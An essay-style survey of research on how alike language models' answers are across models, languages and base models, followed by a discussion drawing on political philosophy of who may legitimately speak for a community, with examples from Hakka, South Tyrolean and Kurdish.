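In October 2026, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues added a comparison with human answers in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from a collection in which volunteers had written about three answers to each prompt, and had 23 open models answer every prompt 50 times.

| Source of the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
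| The same model, asked twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Switching to a different model therefore closed about half the gap between one model and a group of people. Pairs of models were more alike than pairs of people in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, one of the languages the models translated into worst. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text in Basque and Japanese, which made their answers look varied without adding any ideas.

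Length might explain part of the difference between models and people, because the models' answers were about four times as long as people's. Davey and colleagues found that a single model's repetitiveness hardly changed when they cut all answers to 500 characters, but they didn't repeat this check for pairs of different models. Ten of the languages were European, and none came from South Asia.

They also found that the better a model translated into a language, the more alike its answers in that language were, compared with people's answers. This is a correlation, so improving a model's Basque won't necessarily make its Basque answers more uniform. But speakers of small languages can't assume that better language support will bring them more varied answers.

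One-word answers avoid the problems with length and embeddings. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree," to 105 models from more than 20 developers and collected up to eight answers per prompt from each model. Oak made up 95% of the tree answers. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with published data on the first answer that came to people's minds. The most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. For example, when asked for a tree, 31% of people said oak. In 14 categories, Parikh also gave each model a single vote, so that repeated answers from the same model couldn't inflate the result. The models' votes had as much variety as 2.2 equally common answers, compared with 8.9 for people.

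The people were American students from around 2004 who had listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave one word. Students from a single country probably agree more than the world's population does, so the true gap between people and models may be wider. The models were more varied in one category, countries, where 66% of the students named the United States while the models mostly spread their answers over Japan, France and Canada. People from many nations would presumably have named many different countries, so the students may not represent humanity well in this category either.

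Models that avoid the most common answer often give the same alternative. When a model asked for a condiment didn't answer ketchup, the answer was mustard 91% of the time. In an earlier round with 44 models, a request for an unusual fruit produced durian in 44% of answers and rambutan in 34%. A user who asks three chatbots a question may therefore get much less variety than from three people, even when the user requests something unusual.

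These results matter because the models come from competing developers and gave similar answers even though many others were acceptable. The questions were not about values, and it does no harm if every chatbot names an oak. But Zhang and colleagues found a similar concentration on questions where values do matter, with 21 models all leaning towards secular and self-expressive answers.

### Do the base models already agree?

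Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the preferences that make models' answers similar come from pretraining. If so, communities that tune the same base model differently may still end up with similar models. The researchers asked three base models to complete metaphors. With a plain prompt, the answers were fairly varied. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." at the start, as a chatbot might, the same models repeated certain comparisons more often, without any further training. The table shows each model's most common comparison and how often it appeared.

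| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |

All three base models gave a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language, but their answers differed for time and nostalgia. A different base model can therefore add some variety, though not on every subject.

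Fortier and colleagues then tested how easily fine-tuning can change a model's favourite metaphor. They fine-tuned Llama's base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics, plus one new metaphor for each of the five topics. When the new metaphor used a comparison that the model already favoured, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of its answers. Comparisons with food had almost no effect. After training on a metaphor of time as a sandwich, for example, the model still favoured comparing time to a river. The sandwich comparison became established only when the training set contained five to seven copies of it.

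This fits the earlier finding that answers often narrow during instruction tuning. The base model already favours certain answers, and tuning makes it give them more consistently. Parikh's results partly support this. When base models ranked the most common answers in each category, each put the chatbots' most common answer first 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. But tuning can also promote a word that the base model hardly uses. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after instruction tuning it did so 14% of the time.

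The fine-tuning experiments used one small model and a few metaphors, and Fortier and colleagues didn't examine the pretraining text. Still, the results are a warning to a community that plans to adapt an open model with a handful of examples. The community may have to repeat any judgments that go against the base model's habits several times in the training data. It should also check who wrote the examples, since a chatbot's answers will contain the chatbot's own favourites.

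### One model asked for four different answers

Zhang and colleagues' sampling experiments show that a single model can produce a wider range of values than it does by default. They were studying how developers collect the comparisons used for preference tuning. Raters usually choose between drafts that a model wrote independently of one another. If all the drafts comfort a grieving user in secular terms, a religious rater can't express a preference for anything else.

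On the 60 everyday prompts from the five-country survey, a set of four independent drafts included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, averaged across the models. If every draft had the same chance q of being traditional, then

1 − (1 − q)⁴ = 0.15,

which makes q about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 independent drafts to have a 60% chance of getting a traditional one.

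The researchers got the same 60% from four drafts by having the model write them together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with at least one survival-minded answer rose from 30% to 53%, though the instruction didn't name tradition, survival or any other value.

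The researchers next tested whether the more varied drafts made better training data. They took prompts from PRISM, the collection of conversations about contested values, and collected three sets of draft answers for each prompt. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the drafts in one set independently and those in another together. The third set contained PRISM's original answers from 21 models. GPT-4o chose the draft that best expressed a target value, such as tradition. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices and had GPT-4o judge whether each trained model's answers expressed the value better than the original model's.

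With independent drafts, the fine-tuned models won about half of the comparisons, no better than chance, even when the drafts came from 21 models. The fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% when one model had written four drafts together. Changing one model's instructions widened the range of values more than collecting answers from 20 more models did.

In the experiment, GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results, and its choices matched the researchers' own labels only 78% to 86% of the time. The experiment also doesn't show whether religious people would recognise the traditional answers as their own. A model that writes four answers at once may still draw on outsiders' impressions, as models often do when they role-play a named group. Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect real preferences in a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same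 five countries.

Some requests for variety work less well. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, such as asking the model to avoid clichés or write as a poet. The answers became more varied as measured by their embeddings, and the most common idea appeared less often, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. Asking for several answers together has an advantage over these prompts because the model can consider its earlier answers when it writes the next one.

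### When a separate model adds something

These experiments strengthen the case for one shared model, but they also show that its developer would have to do more than train it to follow requests for a perspective, since users often don't know which one to ask for. The developer would have to make the model offer several answers without being asked, or use the wider range of drafts to learn what different users prefer.

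They don't show that separate models are pointless, because training after the base can make a large difference. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base model. Parikh scored each model by how unusual its answers were among all the others, taking the average of

−log₂(share of other models' answers that match).

Each extra point means the answers were half as common. The score was 1.61 for v3-0324 and 3.23 for v3.2, so v3.2's answers were about a third as common. Much of that difference came from v3.2 choosing more randomly. At a temperature of 0, the scores were closer, at 1.48 and 2.03.

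Other models differ from the rest more consistently. When asked for a cheese, most models answered cheddar, while Claude Fable 5 answered gouda all eight times. That difference is real, but it doesn't represent any community. A community could check whether its own model adds its perspective by asking the same questions of its members, the open model it started from and the adapted version. If the adapted model's answers differ from the open model's but are no closer to the members', the training has added variety without representing the members any better.

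## Who is entitled to speak for a community?

A community's own model may match its members' answers better than any general model does and still have no right to speak for them. Political philosophers have long debated what entitles one person to speak for others, and we can put their questions to the people who build and run a model. (The model itself can't hold an office or answer for a mistake.)

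### Pitkin's tests

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, described representing as making present again those who are absent. She found that people use the word in several ways, each with its own test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises them. On the formal view, a representative gained the position through a recognised procedure, such as an election, and the represented can punish or remove them. This test shows whether someone holds the role legitimately, but not whether they do it well. On the descriptive view, a representative resembles the group. On the symbolic view, the group accepts someone, such as a monarch, as standing for it. The substantive view concerns what a representative does on the group's behalf.

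| Test | A company's shared model | A community's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation: who gave it the role? | The company | The members, if they chose the body that runs it |
| Accountability: who can punish or remove it? | Mainly investors, customers and courts | The members, if they can replace that body |
| Resemblance: is it like the group? | Often closest to rich, secular populations | Local training doesn't guarantee it |
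| Acceptance: does the group see it as standing for them? | Developers seldom ask | More likely if members helped to build it |
| Acting for others: does it serve the group? | Varies with the question and the user | Depends on which members the body listens to |

Pitkin defines acting for others as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". A representative has to use independent judgment, but the represented can also judge for themselves, so they shouldn't find themselves constantly objecting to what someone does in their name. But people's interests can conflict with their wishes. Pitkin discusses the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, who treated interests as objective facts that don't depend on what anyone wants.

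Burke argued that a representative should follow his own judgment even when his constituents disagree. A developer reasons in much the same way when its chatbot encourages a woman to seek promotion against her neighbours' opinions. But Burke's constituents in Bristol had chosen him and could replace him at the next election, whereas no comparable group chose the developer. Burke's argument can therefore justify the advice, but it doesn't make the chatbot anybody's representative.

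Companies face some accountability without elections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven mechanisms that Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane identified for holding international bodies accountable, including lawsuits, damage to reputation, and pressure from consumers and investors. Several of these constrain AI developers too. But a Hani villager who has never used a chatbot can't pressure its developer by switching to a competitor, even if thousands of tourists read the chatbot's description of her people.

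Pitkin distrusted resemblance as a basis for choosing representatives because it ignores what they do and whether anyone can hold them to account. Later theorists defend it in particular situations. Jane Mansbridge argues that a disadvantaged group may need representatives of its own when it has reason to mistrust outsiders, or when nobody has yet put its interests into words. A person who shares the group's experiences can respond to a new proposal as other members might. A model that only reproduces last year's survey answers can't do this reliably, because the survey was about last year's issues.

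### Spokespeople whom nobody appointed

People can treat a model as a representative even if it fails all of these tests. The philosopher Wendy Salkin calls someone an "informal political representative" when an audience treats them as speaking for a group, although no election or other formal procedure selected them. The audience might attribute the person's words to the whole group, rely on the person to learn what its members want, or invite them to a meeting in its place. *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, describes one of her examples, the only Black person in a room, whom the others treat as speaking for all Black people. Townsend and Lupin point out that this can continue even when the supposed spokesperson and the group both reject it.

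Persona prompts make it easy to let a model speak for a community. If a city planner asks a chatbot what Somali residents think of a new bus route and puts the reply in a report, the planner has made the chatbot a spokesperson for those residents, who may never find out. A disclaimer from the developer won't prevent this, so whoever accepts the answer instead of asking people bears some of the responsibility.

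Salkin allows outsiders to speak for a group in some cases, such as when its members ask them to, can't be present, or would be in danger if they spoke. A gay teenager in a hostile village might ask a chatbot to make arguments that he can't safely make himself. His request gives the chatbot some standing to speak for him, but not for other gay people in the village.

Representatives can also change the people they represent. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, by Thomas Fossen, sets out the problem, raised by the political theorist Lisa Disch, that voters' preferences can't serve as an independent test of politicians who shape them. Suppose 40% of a town agrees with a chatbot about a planned bypass, and after two years of consulting it, 55% do. An auditor would report that the chatbot had become more representative, although only the townspeople had changed. They could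 have been persuaded by good arguments or by repetition, and a survey of their opinions wouldn't show which.

### Alcoff on speaking for people unlike oneself

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. She argued that a speaker's social position affects both what the words mean and how listeners receive them. For instance, an audience may take a professor's account of what migrant cleaners need more seriously than the cleaners' own. Even an accurate and sympathetic account can then strengthen the habit of not asking the cleaners.

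Some people choose to speak only for themselves. Alcoff rejected this as a general rule because what people say always affects others too, and an injustice can persist when influential people stay silent. She wanted anyone considering speaking for others to examine why they want to speak and how their position affects what they say, to remain accountable for their words, and to consider how those words are likely to affect the people concerned.

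A chatbot that refused to describe any group's views would be following the rule that Alcoff rejected. Someone who asked it how the Akha see their relationship to the Hani would learn nothing and keep whatever beliefs they already had. Her questions about motive and effect separate better uses from worse ones. A teacher might use a simulated debate to prepare students for interviews with local farmers, while a company might use 500 simulated farmers to avoid paying for interviews. The text could be identical, but in the second case the real farmers lose their chance to be heard.

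### Haraway on the view from nowhere

Donna Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, made a related argument about objectivity in science. Every observation is made from some position, even with an instrument, since a satellite camera or a microscope selects and processes what it records. Presenting the result as simply how things are hides the choices behind it and makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for them. Haraway called this the "god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". She argued that people become more objective by stating where they stand, accepting that their view is partial, and combining it with other partial views.

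Haraway rejected relativism, the idea that every view is as good as any other. Relativism, she wrote, is "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally", so it avoids responsibility too. She thought that people with little power are often better placed to notice what the powerful overlook, but that their standpoints aren't "innocent" and need the same critical examination as anyone else's.

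Haraway was writing about science, long before language models, but the two positions she criticized correspond closely to two ways of running a shared model. A chatbot that gives its default answer in a neutral voice, without indicating whose judgments shaped it, is an example of the god trick. One that will answer as a Catholic, a Kenyan or a Victorian on request appears to be everywhere equally, although one company's data and tuning shape all three answers.

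A community model has the advantage that its perspective is identifiable. Yet its makers could present one faction's opinion as what "our people" believe, much as the makers of a shared model can present a partial view as universal. Haraway also wrote that communities with unequal power need to be able to translate their knowledge for one another, at least partially, which is hard if each consults only its own model. Her argument favours answers that attribute views to the people who hold them, such as "most bishops hold this, while many lay Catholics disagree", whether models are shared or separate.

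### The case for separate models

Self-determination is the most direct argument for a separate model. Members of a group may have an interest in representing themselves even if they do it no better than outsiders would. A nation can reasonably prefer its own mediocre government to an excellent foreign one, and a people could feel the same way about a model that teaches its children. A group that runs its own model is also free from an outside developer's defaults, which can change with any new release.

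Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern the collection, ownership and use of data about them. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the older FAIR principles for making data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A well-organised public archive of a people's stories could meet every FAIR requirement even if that people had no say over who trains a model on it.

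A community can keep some of this control without training its own model. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) mention SILO, a design that keeps sensitive text in a separate store. The model retrieves text from the store when it answers but is never trained on it, so the owners can withdraw their text later. They also describe UbuntuAI, an exploratory project in which African artists would jointly build a collection of their work and be paid when others license it.

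A more serious difficulty is that "the community" may mean its most powerful members. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin raised this problem in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), an essay about special rights for minority cultures. She argued that many cultures have rules about marriage, divorce and inheritance that give men power over women, and that men usually have more say over the culture's rules. A right that a state grants to the group can therefore strengthen the men who lead it. Okin wanted women to take a full part in negotiating such rights, particularly young women, because older women sometimes help enforce the rules.

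Language models could make this worse, because a model trained to give answers that a council of elders approves of can repeat the council's opinion on divorce to every young woman who asks, in her own language and in the voice of her culture. The problem affects other groups too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, in which a Latino representative inadvertently speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones.

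Okin's critics objected that she was also speaking for others. The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri accused her of judging Muslim women's lives from outside and overlooking women who find grounds for equality within Islam. Bonnie Honig argued that cultures are less uniformly patriarchal than Okin suggested, and that practices like veiling can mean different things to different women who follow them. A shared model that treats every religious woman as a victim would deserve the same criticism. So Okin's argument is a reason to ask who controls a community model, but it doesn't show that an outside company would serve the women better.

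Will Kymlicka, who defends minority rights, replied to Okin by distinguishing external protections from internal restrictions. External protections shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, while internal restrictions limit what its own members may do. A community that stops a foreign company from training on its archive is using an external protection. If its leaders stop women in the community from using the same archive to build a different model, they are imposing an internal restriction. A licence that gives the leaders sole control does both, because it keeps out the company and the dissenters.

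Another possible safeguard is the freedom to leave, which Chandran Kukathas considers the main protection group members need. Okin answered that girls who get little schooling and marry early often can't realistically leave. Leaving a chatbot is much easier than leaving a village, because a user can open a different chatbot. But if the leaders' model is the only one that works well in her language, she has to use another language to get a second opinion.

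### The case for a shared model

A shared model can serve people whom no organised group represents. Someone who has left a religion, has parents from two communities or lives far from other speakers of their language may not fit any community model, or may not want the one meant for them. A shared model can also expose users to views from outside their group, and it gives people who disagree a common starting point. This would reduce the risk that separate models create the sealed subcultures that Underwood feared deepfakes would produce.

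Defenders of a shared model can also argue that it doesn't need to represent people. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer suggest that international bodies, which can't hold elections among everyone they affect, may instead represent discourses, or shared ways of understanding an issue. A chatbot could similarly set out the main positions on land reform without claiming to be a farmer or a landlord. This approach fits well with Overton pluralism and avoids the false impression of authority that a persona can give.

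However, someone has to decide which positions are reasonable and which wording is neutral. A company that makes these decisions for a billion people has more influence over public debate than most newspapers, even if it tries hard to be fair. Suresh and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2023 attempt to share these decisions with the public. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be representative, voted on principles for a model and could propose their own. Anthropic kept the principles with high agreement and dropped the more controversial ones, such as those about whether to put individual or collective good first.

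This procedure stops a narrow majority from imposing its view, but the model will still have to answer questions in which individual and collective good conflict. If the procedure drops a principle because the public disputes it, those answers will depend on the training text, the raters and the developer's other rules, which makes the decision less visible.

Developers could instead let a panel of ordinary citizens decide the disputed questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a precedent from British Columbia, where a citizens' assembly whose members were neither politicians nor elected designed a new voting system for the province. Such a panel would have better authority than a company's staff, provided the company had to follow the panel's decision. Developers would still need to settle which country's citizens should decide for a product that people use worldwide.

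### Why communities can hardly shape a universal model

Suresh and colleagues doubt that more consultation can solve this problem. In 2024 they reviewed how outsiders could influence foundation models, using a four-level scale: consultation, inclusion, collaboration and ownership. Preference tuning with human raters stayed at consultation throughout, because raters only rank answers to serve goals the developer has set. Public votes on principles rated higher for who took part, but participants had no say over whether to build the model, what data to use or where to deploy it. Outside experts who tested models for weaknesses sometimes discussed their findings with the developers, but the developers still decided what to change.

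The paper calls this limit the "participatory ceiling" and gives two reasons for it. Developers have little incentive to share control, since community boards could criticise them publicly and expose them to regulation. A universal model also isn't built for a particular setting that people could be experts on. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of a tutoring program in her own classroom, but much less about whether models in general should value "being respectful" above "conveying clear intentions". Making the model open or handing it to a university wouldn't remove the second obstacle, because one central body would still be building it for everybody.

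Suresh and colleagues therefore propose two further layers on top of the foundation model:

- The "subfloor" contains shared data, adapted models, audits and rules for one field, such as healthcare or journalism. Charities, unions, local governments or advocacy groups would own it.
- The "surface" is a particular tool in a particular place. The people it affects help to design it, and they can decide not to use it at all.

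Their medical example is software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. A single clinic would struggle to collect enough speech in every dialect, while a foundation model's developer knows little about how patients in one neighbourhood describe pain. In the middle layer, an organisation in a mainly Black community could contribute recordings of African American Language, and Black midwives could identify errors that endanger mothers. An Asian American organisation could contribute recordings of its members' accents and identify errors that matter in mental health care. Both organisations would use the resulting speech model, and each clinic would decide with its patients whether to adopt it.

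The middle layer can also put pressure on the layer below. In the journalism example, writers and publishers pool their copyright claims through a union to demand the removal of their work from training sets and negotiate payment for future use, which a freelance reporter could hardly do alone.

These cases are all hypothetical, although Suresh and colleagues discussed each with an expert in the field. They acknowledge that a middle layer for something as broad as the English language could become as centralised as the foundation model, and that it is unclear who would be liable if a flaw in the foundation model caused harm in a clinic. They also acknowledge that participation takes time, which poor and overworked people have least of, and that a company could use participation for publicity while changing nothing.

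Organising by field means that no one has to represent a whole community, an advantage the paper doesn't stress. A midwife can speak with authority about Black mothers' care without speaking for Black voters or churchgoers, and someone else can take part in the layer for schools. This makes it harder for one set of leaders to control everything, but someone still has to decide which practitioners to invite in each field.

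### Who decides what is authentic?

Language is a useful test because it looks less political than religion or family life. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) examines Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan that has been losing speakers to Mandarin. A chatbot that works badly in Hakka may push people towards Mandarin, but one that works well may still favour a single variety and teach learners that the others are wrong. Chang argues that we should judge AI-generated Hakka by which varieties survive and who controls the result, not only by how much of it there is.

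Speakers of a language disagree about vocabulary, spelling and which new expressions are acceptable. A developer who asks "the community" to correct a model may hear mostly from recognised experts, speakers of the dominant variety and people with good internet access. Chang therefore wants developers to record disagreements instead of treating them as errors to remove, and to give communities enforceable rights to correct the model. People who chat with the model in Hakka haven't, by doing so, agreed to let anyone train on their words. The paper offers these ideas as proposals to test and reports no measurements of any existing system.

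Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026), in *Versteasch du mi?*, support community review of language models but warn that it can turn into policing, with one faction deciding what counts as correct speech. One of their two cases is the German dialects of South Tyrol in northern Italy, which about 300,000 people use every day. These dialects have no international language code of their own, so databases include them under Bavarian, which has around 15 million speakers. A model that scores well on Bavarian may therefore still handle South Tyrolean poorly.

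Speakers may not want authentic output anyway. Platzgummer and colleagues cite a survey of 327 speakers of German dialects, who cared more about software that understands dialect than software that produces it. In line with this preference, a South Tyrolean project adapted OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, to turn spoken dialect into written standard German, and the share of words it got wrong fell from 56% to 12%. Developers of such software don't have to decide how to write the dialect, so they avoid the main dispute about authenticity.

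A much smaller kind of model would give speakers direct control over every word. Fendji (2026), in *Towards Model as a Library*, proposes speech tools for African languages that work offline on a phone. Speakers record each term, such as the name of a crop, perhaps five to ten times. When someone answers a survey question aloud, the software either matches the answer to a recorded term or rejects it, so it can't make up an answer, though it may pick the wrong term. Fendji has designed this system but not yet built it. Even if every word comes from the community, somebody has to compile the list, and Fendji leaves open who decides what a term means and who settles disputes between dialects.

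### A Kurdish model for whom?

Suppose a charity offers to pay for a Kurdish chatbot and asks the Kurdish community how the chatbot should write. According to Platzgummer and colleagues, over 40 million people speak varieties of Kurdish, mainly in Turkey, Iraq, Iran, Syria and Armenia. Northern Kurdish has 15 to 20 million speakers and is written in a Latin alphabet. Central Kurdish has about 10 million and is written in an Arabic-based script. Speakers of Zazaki and Hawrami identify as Kurds, but scholars disagree about whether their languages are varieties of Kurdish.

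A vote can't settle who belongs to a community, because the charity must first decide who may vote. If all Kurds vote on how to treat Hawrami, speakers of the larger varieties will outnumber Hawrami speakers. If only Hawrami speakers vote, the charity has already treated them as a separate community.

The charity could simply pool everything that exists. Platzgummer and colleagues list about 200 hours of recordings each for Northern and Central Kurdish, 20 for Hawrami, 10 for Southern Kurdish, and 2 each for Zazaki and Laki. Of the 434 hours in total, the two largest varieties would supply

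400 / 434 ≈ 92%.

A model trained on this collection without extra weight for the other varieties would mostly learn those two. Southern Kurdish speakers use a script similar to that of Central Kurdish, so developers may be tempted to give them the Central version. Platzgummer and colleagues expect that some speakers would then adopt Central Kurdish online, while others would switch to Persian or Arabic, which most of those under 50 already speak well. A tool meant to support Kurdish could therefore speed up the loss of Southern Kurdish.

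Six separate models would avoid that hierarchy, but 2 hours of speech is very little to build on, and each new model would need its own money and staff. A compromise seems more promising, in which all the groups share computing, software and a base model, while speakers of each variety control their own recordings, spelling rules and tests. The chatbot would reply in the variety and script the user chose. No group could veto another's spelling, and where speakers of one variety disagreed, the model could accept several forms.

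This arrangement handles spelling fairly well, because two spellings can coexist without harming anyone, but gender roles are harder. The panel for one variety might consist mostly of older male writers and religious scholars. They might do excellent work on vocabulary, but reject as foreign to Kurdish culture every answer that supports a daughter's claim to an equal inheritance. Many people may agree with them. But Pitkin would ask who chose them to judge such questions and whether the daughters can replace them, and speakers may have accepted the panel only as experts on words.

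The charity could limit the panel's authority to language. On inheritance, the chatbot would explain the applicable law and describe the positions of Kurdish clerics, women's groups and others, attributing each one. A conservative user could still ask for religious guidance and receive it, labelled as religious. The panel might reasonably object that a foreign charity is now deciding which Kurdish views count. The charity could answer that objection better if Kurdish women had helped to write the rule.

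Some of those women might still want a model of their own. Whether they can build one depends on the licence for the recordings. If it gives the panel sole control, they can't use even their own recordings. The licence could instead let contributors take their own recordings to another project, while still requiring an outside company to ask permission.
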